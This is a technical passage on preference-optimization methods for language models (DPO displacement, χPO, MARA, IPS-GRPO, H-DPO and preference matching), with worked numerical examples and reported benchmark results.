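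Fisch and colleagues analyze a model that draws each word independently. If such a model has a four-word vocabulary and "very good answer" is preferred to "very bad answer", the shared words cancel in the loss, so training only raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad". From a uniform start, the probability of the preferred response first rises from 1 in 64 to about 1 in 46. Once each score has moved by 3, it has fallen below 1 in 500, and "good good good" has a probability of 75 percent. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards would still give only a 65 percent chance that people prefer the right response, so training would keep moving the scores in the same direction.

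Razin and colleagues found similar behavior in real language models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. These drops are hard to attribute to limited capacity, long responses or interactions between many training examples, as earlier work had done, because the setup has only one prompt and one-word answers.

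Their explanation concerns the vectors the model uses to score words. A simplified version places words on one axis from negative to affirmative, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The gradient moves the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1. A unit step changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. "No" rises relative to "Never", which reduces the loss, but both fall relative to "Yes".

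For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. They add up the model's internal vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the preferred responses' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance, an earlier measure of similarity, didn't predict displacement.

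"Unintentional Unalignment" also reports an attempt to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores avoided the drop. Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred responses also avoided it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Likelihood displacement occurred with IPO too, so a bounded target isn't enough to prevent it.

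*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to interference between pairs as another cause of displacement, since an update on one comparison also changes the probabilities of related responses in other comparisons. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to implicit rewards that ignore the probability of unseen responses, which is the problem in the three-response example. These explanations are compatible. Without a constraint on unseen responses, probability can shift away from the compared responses, and the similarity of the responses helps determine where it goes.

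The harm depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO weakened performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues, however, consider moderate displacement useful for diversity and generalization. They note that existing methods such as SimPO limit it by stopping training early, and AlphaPO also controls it by changing the shape of the reward.

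### Strong preferences under a power reward

The shape of the implicit reward determines how a policy can fit a strong preference. For the α-family, this reward is (β/α)(1 − u^(−α)), which is bounded above when α is positive and bounded below when α is negative.

Suppose people prefer one response to another at odds of 99 to 1, which requires a reward gap of 4.6. The table shows the u that the rejected response must have at β = 1 when the preferred response's probability is a tenth of its reference value, equal to it, or ten times it.

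| Implicit reward | Preferred at 0.1 | Preferred at 1 | Preferred at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.069 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| α = ½ | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.15 |
| Logarithm (α = 0) | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| α = −1 | impossible | impossible | 5.4 |
| Logarithm plus linear | 0.0011 | 0.027 | 5.9 |

At α = 1, the reward gap comes mainly from lowering the rejected response's probability, since raising the preferred response's probability barely helps. Even if the preferred response's probability could rise without limit, the ratio of the rejected response's probability to its reference value would have to fall below 0.22. In general, this ratio, u, must be less than (β/(αd))^(1/α), where d is the reward gap.

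The first column shows that if both responses have lost at least nine tenths of their probability, α = 1 predicts a 99-to-1 preference even though the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown only about 1.5-fold. As a side effect of a positive α, a policy can therefore fit strong preferences even after displacement has made both responses rare. In the earlier example with a 2-to-1 preference and an unseen C, probabilities of 0.0152, 0.0148 and 0.97 also fit the preference perfectly at α = 1.

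When preferences are unanimous, the gap still grows without limit under a positive α, and the rejected response's probability still goes to zero for any β, but more slowly than under the log reward. At α = 1, doubling a large gap roughly halves that probability. Under the log reward, doubling the gap squares the factor by which training has reduced the ratio of the rejected response's probability to the preferred response's.

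At α = −1, the preferred response's probability has to rise, because its u must be at least d/β, which is 4.6 here. In the three-response example, a 2-to-1 preference requires π(A) to exceed π(B) by 0.23, so C can't get more than 0.77. If everyone prefers A, the only optimum is always to answer A. Unseen responses then get no probability, but β again doesn't restrain the policy. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, the optimum can also give responses zero probability, which rules out DPO-style training, as noted earlier.

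### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, avoid the zeros by adding the two penalties together. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's β log u with

β(u + log u),

the last row of the table. It also limits how large a reward gap between two compared responses can count in the loss. The logarithm dominates for responses that have become rare and keeps their target probabilities above zero. The linear term dominates for responses that have risen, and makes further increases expensive.

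χPO's target u solves u + log u = (r − λ)/β. In the running example with a uniform reference and β = 1, the target probabilities are 0.47, 0.34 and 0.18. These are close to DPO's target at β = 2, because u + log u is twice as steep as log u near u = 1. The two targets differ much more for rare responses with high rewards. If rewards range from 0 to R, DPO's target can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β), while χPO's limit is roughly 1 + R/β.

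This limit matters because estimated rewards are least reliable for rare responses. Huang and colleagues show that the average error in the learned reward gaps under another policy can be about √(1 + χ²) times the typical error on pairs drawn from the reference model, where χ² is that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference (in the halved form). For a policy that always gives the same response, with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the factor is about 71. This policy's reverse KL is 9.2, while its chi-squared divergence is about 5,000. A chi-squared penalty grows faster than the possible error and eventually exceeds it, but a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity.

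The resulting guarantee compares χPO's policy with any chosen alternative π_c. With a well-chosen β, its average reward falls short of π_c's by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C log(|Π|/δ)/n), where C = E_{π_c}[π_c/π_ref].

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| the number of candidate policies, V a limit on the gaps between implicit rewards, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the reference policy's responses cover π_c. If π_c always gives the same response, C is 1 divided by the probability that the reference policy gives that response. The known bounds for DPO depend instead on coverage of the worst-covered policy in the class.

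Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. A baseline response has a reward of ½ and a reference probability of ½. A good response has a reward of 1 and a bad one has a reward of 0, and each has a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth response has a reward of 0 and the remaining probability. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither the good nor the bad response appears in the data. Nothing in the data then distinguishes the two, so the learned reward may swap them. The table shows the resulting policies for that case, which I calculated.

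| Method | Probability of baseline | Probability of bad response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| DPO, β = 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.497 |

At β = 0.05, DPO moves almost all its probability to a response that nobody compared, and every response in the data becomes less likely. This is likelihood displacement caused by wrong extrapolation. A larger β largely prevents it here, so the example shows a worse trade-off rather than a complete failure. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β. They show that adding a supervised term to DPO also fails in that construction, unless the set of candidate policies is convex, which they consider unrealistic for language models. Fisch and colleagues propose two remedies. This result counts against the first, a forward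 KL penalty toward the reference. The second fits the policy to a separately trained reward model, whose finite scores rule out infinite gaps.

χPO's guarantee has demanding conditions. The comparisons must come from the reference model and follow the Bradley–Terry model. For preferences that can be circular, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can obtain a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the best policy. The most important condition is the limit V, which applies to all responses, including unseen ones. Without it, χPO's loss would still accept a policy that gives C 97 percent in the three-response example, since the logarithm takes over when A and B are rare. At β = 1, B and C would then have implicit rewards about 7.5 apart, so a limit of 4, for example, would exclude that policy. The clipping in the loss doesn't enforce this limit, because it only affects compared pairs.

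Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. They reported win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO (%) | χPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 |

χPO tolerates long training and a small β far better than DPO. At the standard setting in the first row, which is also the best for both methods, the difference is within the noise. The same β also restrains χPO more strongly, and its policies stayed closer to the reference. A comparison at equal distance from the reference would show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the penalty.

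*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a different test for a penalty, proving that f can prevent displacement only if its minimum lies at u = 1 or above. DPO's u log u has its minimum at 0.37 and χPO's mixed function at 0.57, so both fail in their usual form. However, adding a multiple of u − 1 to f moves the minimum without changing the pairwise loss, so passing the test doesn't show that a loss prevents displacement. The paper describes the condition as necessary but not proven sufficient. Its loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and matched DPO on standard benchmarks, but the main experiments used only one model and one dataset.

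## Changing the target through the reward or the reference model

Chi-squared preference optimization changes the target by changing the penalty. A developer with an explicit reward can instead keep the reverse KL penalty and change the reward or the reference probabilities.

### Imitating one penalty with another reward

As in the derivation of DPO, any distribution h that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference is the reverse KL target for the reward β log(h/π_ref). Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, apply this to the targets of other f-divergence penalties. The replacement for a reward r is

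r̃(y) = β log (f′)^(−1)((r(y) − λ)/β),

plus any constant. If the original target excludes a response, the replacement would have to be minus infinity there, so the equivalence holds only for targets with full support.

In the running example, A, B and C have rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The table gives the rewards that make reverse KL training at β = 1 reproduce the target of another penalty, with C's reward again set to zero.

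| Penalty to imitate | Uniform reference | Reference of 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.43, 0.63, 0 | 2.08, 0.77, 0 |
| α = −1 (chi-squared type) | 3.91, 3.44, 0 | 1.54, 1.17, 0 |

For forward KL, Zhang and Ba prove that the replacement reward is a convex function of the original reward, so it increases differences among the best responses relative to those among the worst. For α = −1, the function is concave.

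The two columns differ even though the human preferences are the same, because λ depends on the reference and on the rewards of all the other responses to the prompt. So no single function applied to a reward model's scores can reproduce the effect of another penalty on every prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) faces a similar problem in training policies for use with an extra step at inference time, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. A transformed reward with a KL penalty can produce the best policy for such a procedure, but the right transformation depends on the procedure, the reference and the reward model, so *InfAlign* uses a more practical family of transformations instead.

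Even with the exact replacement, the policy changes differently during training. In the policy gradient, an f-divergence penalty gives each sampled response a weight of r − βf′(u), where u = π/π_ref, while the imitation gives it r̃ − β log u. At the start, u is 1 for every response, so neither penalty has any effect. With the uniform reference, B's reward is 0.14 above average under the forward KL penalty and 0.06 below average in the imitation. The first update therefore raises B's probability under the forward KL penalty and lowers it in the imitation, although both targets give B a probability of 0.27.

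If the policy can't reach the target, the endpoints differ too. The imitation fits the policy to the target with reverse KL, and in the earlier case where B and C had to have equal probability, that fit gave A less probability than the forward KL penalty did. The equivalence also assumes that the penalty applies to whole responses. For reasoning models, Zhang and Ba recommend a penalty on each token, whose gradient ignores how a token affects divergence later in the response.

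### Transforming a score before training

f-DPO and AlphaPO transform the policy's own probability and fit the result to human comparisons. The target then depends on the inverse of the transformation, which is why a logarithm of the probability leads to an exponential of the reward. Transforming an external score works in the opposite direction. If a reward model or checker gives response y a positive score φ(y), and the developer uses log φ as the reward, the KL target is proportional to

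π_ref(y) exp(log φ(y)/β) = π_ref(y) φ(y)^(1/β).

With φ itself as the reward, the target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(φ(y)/β). The table compares the two targets for scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a uniform reference.

| β | Target with reward log φ | Target with reward φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.29, 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.946, 0.047, 0.006 |

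If the reward is log φ, multiplying every score φ by ten leaves the target unchanged. If the reward is φ itself, it has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Adding a constant to every score changes the target only when the reward is log φ. When a checker gives scores of 1 or 0, using log φ makes the target the reference model filtered to answers that score 1, whatever the value of β, but wrong answers then get a reward of negative infinity.

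*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses a logarithmic reward of this kind with φ = σ(r − r₀), where r is the Bradley–Terry reward and r₀ is the reward of a chosen comparison response. If φ is the probability that a response is good, training at β = 1 amounts to ordinary conditioning, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text. The transformation also has diminishing returns, since improving an already good response barely raises φ.

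With B as the comparison response, φ is 2/3 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/4 for C. For a uniform reference, the target probabilities are 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18, compared with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the untransformed reward. With C as the comparison response, they are 0.41, 0.36 and 0.24. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt normally leaves the target unchanged, but here the choice of r₀ affects it.

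### Making good responses equally likely

KL training keeps the reference's odds between equally good responses, which GX-Chen and colleagues identify as one source of collapse. Their remedy, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), picks a threshold τ for a good response and an anchor z, the good response that the reference makes most likely. Every response with a reward of at least τ then gets the reward

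r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. In the target formula, the last term cancels π_ref(y), so every good response has the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β).

The change in reward is small. In the earlier example, the three correct responses have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the second is the anchor. At β = 0.1, MARA raises the first and third rewards from 1 to 1.08 and 1.02. This changes the target probabilities from 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 to one third each.

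A second version of the algorithm keeps the rewards of equally good responses unchanged and replaces their reference probabilities with the anchor's. The two versions have the same gradient under a reverse KL penalty but differ under a forward KL penalty. The proof of equal probabilities covers only reverse KL. In this example, combining the adjusted rewards with a forward KL penalty would overshoot, giving the three correct responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.22 and 0.23.

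MARA also removes the reference's protection against errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model wrongly marks 1,000 strings of gibberish as correct, each with a reference probability of one in a billion. At small β, the ordinary target gives these strings a total probability of about two in a million. MARA's target gives each one the same probability as a correct response, so together they receive 99.7 percent of the total probability. Training would rarely find such strings, so the problem matters more at the exact optimum than in a short run.

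Some of GX-Chen and colleagues' MARA runs did not keep both answers on the earlier task of answering with a random 1 or 2. One possible reason is that MARA changes the target distribution without increasing how strongly the objective penalizes deviation from it. At β = 0.001, a policy that always gives one answer scores only 0.0007 lower than a policy that gives each answer half the time.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. They added MARA to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. The second reward column shows scores from a reward model not used in training, and the last column counts functionally different answers.

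| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

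The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward model and 0.25 for distinct answers, so the reverse KL version, which the theory covers, is hard to distinguish from RLOO on either measure. The forward KL version has a clearer lead. Creative answers have no checker, so the threshold was an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, which meant the target moved as the policy improved.

GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for drug discovery models that write chemical formulas. The number of unique high-scoring molecules rose by about 4 percent on both tasks at a reward threshold of 0.80, and by 11 and 12 percent at 0.85. Broader structural diversity hardly changed.

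### Probabilities proportional to reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, want better outcomes to be more likely, but only in proportion to their rewards. They blame collapse on the feedback described earlier, in which an outcome's current probability multiplies its own update. Their correction, *inverse probability scaling*, divides the reward of outcome o by its probability p(o) under the policy and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The average gradient is then

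Σ p(o) (r(o)/p(o)) ∇log p(o) = Σ r(o) ∇log p(o).

With nonnegative rewards, this is, up to a positive factor, the gradient of a forward KL fit to a target proportional to r. The method depends on holding p(o) constant during differentiation, because the average of r/p under the policy is the sum of all the rewards, which does not depend on the policy and so has zero gradient.

Adding a constant to the reward now changes the target. Using the strengths 6, 3 and 1 as rewards gives a target of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Using their logarithms gives 0.62, 0.38 and 0, and adding 1 to each logarithm gives 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17. A KL penalty moves the result closer to the reference model.

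The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates p(o) from how often an outcome appears in a group of samples, with a floor ε to prevent extreme weights. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, it cut the distance between the policy's distribution and the reward-proportional target from 0.028 to 0.003. Sinha and colleagues then used HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has a known set of valid hypotheses, and measured the share of that set the trained language model produced.

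| Task | GRPO (%) | FlowRL (%) | IPS-GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are much too large to be noise, but they may not come from reaching the stated target. The causal-graph result used groups of 16 and a floor of 0.2, so an outcome that appears once in a group gets the same multiplier as one that appears three times. The correction applies only to outcomes that make up more than a fifth of the samples, which is enough to stop a few hypotheses from dominating but doesn't enforce proportionality among the rest. With the same group size and a floor of 0.1, coverage was 33 percent.

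The method also works only if outcomes repeat. If all 16 responses in a group are different, as they usually are for long free text, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so every reward gets the same multiplier and GRPO's normalization removes it. A developer would first have to sort responses into categories by meaning or final answer. Even then, variety within a category can disappear. In a grid with two equally good destinations, IPS-GRPO kept visiting both but used only a few of the possible paths to each.

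Sinha and colleagues also tested molecule design, using the same two reward functions as GX-Chen and colleagues. The table shows the number of unique molecules above each reward threshold, alongside each team's own REINVENT baseline.

| Task and threshold | REINVENT (GX-Chen) | MARA | REINVENT (Sinha) | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
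| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

IPS-GRPO improves on its baseline far more than MARA improves on its own, but the baselines disagree too much to compare the methods. On ALL-AMIDE, REINVENT found 100 molecules above 0.80 within about 1,400 evaluations in one study, but only a single molecule within 5,000 evaluations in the other.

A developer can also specify the desired output frequencies directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model according to how its output frequencies across categories compare with a chosen distribution, using four measures of distance. One chosen distribution gave two categories zero probability, so the reverse KL version needed a smoothed copy.

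### Tempering the reference

The reverse KL penalty contains two terms, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards responses the reference considers likely. Normally both have weight β. Giving the entropy H(π) its own weight ω changes the objective to

E_π[r + β log π_ref] + ω H(π).

Since H(π) is −E_π[log π], this equals ω times the average of

log(π_ref^(β/ω) exp(r/ω)) − log π.

Maximizing this objective minimizes the reverse KL to a target proportional to π_ref^(β/ω) exp(r/ω), by the same argument as for the ordinary objective. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same result. The exponent β/ω *tempers* the reference, flattening it if β/ω < 1 and sharpening it if β/ω > 1.

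Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, build this into DPO. Their method, H-DPO, changes the loss for a comparison to

−log σ(ω log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))).

They mostly recommend ω slightly below β, to make the policy more mode-seeking. They motivate this with a Gaussian fit in which reverse KL covers two peaks instead of choosing one, but H-DPO is simpler to describe by its target, which is DPO's target raised to the power β/ω and rescaled. With the reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 and β = 1, DPO's target is 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. Setting ω to 0.5 squares these probabilities, which become 0.24, 0.53 and 0.24 after rescaling.

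This is the same as sampling whole responses from DPO's target at a temperature of ω/β. The usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time, which gives a different distribution. Suppose a model starts with token a or b equally often, and that a has one possible continuation while b has ten equally likely ones. At a temperature of 0.5, sampling by token still starts with a half the time. Sampling whole responses at that temperature squares their probabilities and renormalizes them, so 91 percent of responses start with a, because each response starting with b was only a tenth as likely as the one starting with a.

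Omura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model three times at each setting. The benchmarks cover school mathematics, coding, multiple-choice questions and following instructions.

| ω/β | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
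| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

The gain on GSM8K is uncertain because scores varied by about two points between runs. The 1.9-point gain on HumanEval at 0.95 is clearer. Lower ω still helped in mathematics when the model had many attempts at each problem, even after Omura and colleagues tried several sampling temperatures for DPO. Raising ω/β to 1.1 worked better in coding when the model had more than 100 attempts at each problem.

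H-DPO changes the influence of the reward and the reference together. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) controls them separately with a target proportional to π_ref^a exp(br), and shows that an ordinary KL penalty of strength 1 produces this target if the reward is br + (a − 1) log π_ref. Relative to other responses, the extra term lowers the reward of those the reference favors when a is below 1 and raises it when a is above 1. MARA in effect sets a to zero, but only for responses above its threshold. For the running example with b = 1 and the reference that favors C, the targets are as follows.

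| a | Target for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.29, 0.43, 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.39, 0.52 |

Their method doesn't train the policy. It samples candidates from the reference and picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(br + (a − 1) log π_ref). They choose a and b using 200 questions with known answers. They tested the method on multiple-choice science questions, pairing a vision-language model with an artificial reward model whose error rate they controlled. The best a was close to zero when the reward model was accurate, so the reference hardly mattered, and larger when the reward model was mediocre. When the reward model was right less than 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, the best b was negative, because the answer it scored highest was more useful as one to avoid.

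The formula also extends to several language models, each with its own exponent. On GSM8K, this raised Gemma-3-1B's accuracy from 43.7 percent to 60.1 percent. Most of the gain probably came from Phi-3.5-mini, another model in the pool, which scored 81.5 percent by itself. Gemma generated the candidates, but its exponent was almost zero while Phi's was 33.9, so Phi largely determined which candidate was selected. When Phi generated the candidates, accuracy rose only to 83.9 percent, slightly below the 84.5 percent for the best method that simply kept the top-scoring candidate.

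## Which targets reproduce human preferences

A developer can give a policy almost any target by choosing the reward, penalty and reference. Whether that target is faithful to the people who made the comparisons depends on which of three criteria is used. *Prediction* requires the policy's implicit rewards to give the true odds for every pairwise choice. *Proportional sampling* requires the model's answers to appear in proportion to their Bradley–Terry strengths, so an answer preferred 2 to 1 over another appears twice as often. *First-choice matching* requires each answer to appear as often as people would put it first.

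In the running example, proportional sampling and first-choice matching both require probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for A, B and C, because the Plackett–Luce model makes first-choice shares proportional to strengths. Prediction constrains the policy much less, and the table shows four policies that all fit the comparisons perfectly.

| Implicit reward | Reference for A, B, C | Predicted share preferring A to B | Odds of A to B in the model's answers |
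|---|---|---|---|
| Log, β = 1 | uniform | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| Log, β = 0.1 | uniform | 67% | 1,024 to 1 |
| Log, β = 1 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 67% | 2 to 3 |
| Power, α = 1, β = 1 | uniform | 67% | 2.2 to 1 |

Any increasing function of the policy's probability can be used as the reward to predict human preferences, provided that its range covers the reward gaps and the resulting probabilities can sum to 1. SimPO's predictions are inaccurate because of its margin, and EXO's because of its hard labels, not because of the shape of either reward.

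Proportional sampling leaves no such freedom. Let the implicit reward be g(π(y)), with no reference model, and take two responses with probabilities a and b. A perfect fit makes g(a) − g(b) equal to the human log-odds, and proportional sampling makes those log-odds equal to log a − log b. So g(a) − log a must equal g(b) − log b for any two probabilities that can occur together. With three or more possible responses, this forces g to be log π plus a constant, which is the log reward with β = 1. (With only two responses, other functions also work, such as −log(1 − π).)

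Adding a reference model multiplies the model's odds by the reference odds. The resulting odds match human preferences, whatever those preferences are, only if β = 1 and the reference is uniform.

### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, reach the same conclusion from the side of the penalty. (This is not the team behind Cal-DPO.) They maximize the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) and look for every function R that leads to proportional sampling, which they call *preference matching*. The Lagrange condition is

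r + R(π) + πR′(π) + λ = 0.

Proportional sampling means that r = log π plus a constant, so R + πR′ must equal −log π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of πR, and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms have the same average for every policy. What remains is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

They use *preference collapse* for the opposite extreme, in which a lopsided reference nearly eliminates a minority preference. They argue that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence doesn't help. Their formula for those targets has the same normalization error as Wang and colleagues' first version, but the conclusion holds because responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference. The same error undermines their extension to preference models that replace the exponential with another function.

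When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in response length cause this imbalance. For example, ten extra tokens with a probability of one half each make a response 1,024 times less likely.

Removing the reference caused a different problem, because the pure entropy bonus made OPT-1.3B, a small language model, produce unreadable text. Its perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean per-token probability, was about 2,344, compared with 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of possible meaningless responses, which also dominated the toy model of text in the discussion of AlphaPO.

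A uniform reference is a questionable ideal even among sensible responses. Suppose B has two equally good phrasings, each with strength 3. Proportional sampling then gives B a total of 46 percent, up from 30, although nobody's opinion has changed. A reference that splits B's probability between the phrasings keeps the total at 30 percent. The reference therefore corrects for the number of ways to express each opinion, even though it also distorts preferences between opinions.

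The practical version of preference matching keeps the KL penalty where the reference probability is below a threshold and uses the entropy bonus elsewhere. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1. The matching divergence is the average KL divergence from the policy's probability split between two responses to the reward model's.

| Method | Matching divergence | Length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
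|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 |

The best result is 29 percent below standard RLHF but still a poor match. A policy would score 1.57 if it always gave a response to which the reward model assigns only 21 percent of the pair's probability. The theorem also may not apply to these runs, because the threshold may act on single tokens rather than whole responses. At most three whole responses can have a reference probability of 0.3 or more, and long ones almost never do, so a threshold on whole responses would be unlikely to produce such large effects. If it acts on tokens, each token with a reference probability above a threshold of 0.3 can raise the objective by as much as 1.2 compared with the standard penalty, which would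 explain why the answers more than doubled in length.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference but reduce its influence on the target. They point out that if 80 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the usual target at β = 0.1 gives the other answer a probability of about one in a million. Their Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives entropy its own weight ω, as in the tempering formula. SPL uses the same loss as Omura and colleagues' H-DPO, but with ω above β, whereas Omura and colleagues mostly set it below.

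At ω = 1, the target odds are the human odds multiplied by the reference odds raised to the power β. With β = 0.1 and the reference that favors C, the target is 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, close to people's shares. Long answers are harder because the reference odds between them can be 10^20 to 1, which still leaves a factor of 100. In practice, quality fell at high ω, and Slocum and colleagues found the best results between ω = β and ω = 1. Çağatan and Akgün's runs with an entropy bonus were unstable, which is another reason not to rely on entropy alone.

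### Two blocs with opposite rankings

Slocum and colleagues' proof that ω = 1 recovers first-choice shares assumes the Plackett–Luce model when there are more than two answers. If instead 51 percent of people rank A over B over C, and 49 percent rank C over B over A, the first-choice shares are 51 percent for A, 0 percent for B and 49 percent for C.

If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each by 51 to 49, the Bradley–Terry model can't fit all three results, because the first two imply that A beats C by about 52 to 48. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.027 for A, 0 for B and −0.027 for C. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the log reward's target gives them 34.2, 33.3 and 32.4 percent, respectively. At β = 0.01, it gives them 93, 6.5 and 0.4 percent, so C almost disappears even though it wins 49 percent of its comparisons.

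Changing the penalty can't fix this. With a uniform reference, every f-divergence target gives a higher-reward response at least as much probability as a lower-reward one. B has a higher reward than C, but matching first choices requires giving B 0 and C 49 percent. A reference that almost never produces B could lead to the right shares, but the information about B would then come from the reference rather than the comparisons.

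These comparisons don't determine the first-choice shares, and collecting more of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose that in another population 2 percent rank A over B over C and the other 98 percent are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. Every comparison again goes 51 to 49, but the first-choice shares are 34.7, 32.7 and 32.7 percent. The target at β = 1 is close to these shares but far from those of the two blocs.

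*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in general, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same pairwise shares. Recording who made each judgment would help tell such mixtures apart. Among people who judge both A against B and B against C, 51 percent of the two-bloc population prefer A to B and B to C, compared with 18 percent of the other population. Developers could also ask people which answer they like best.

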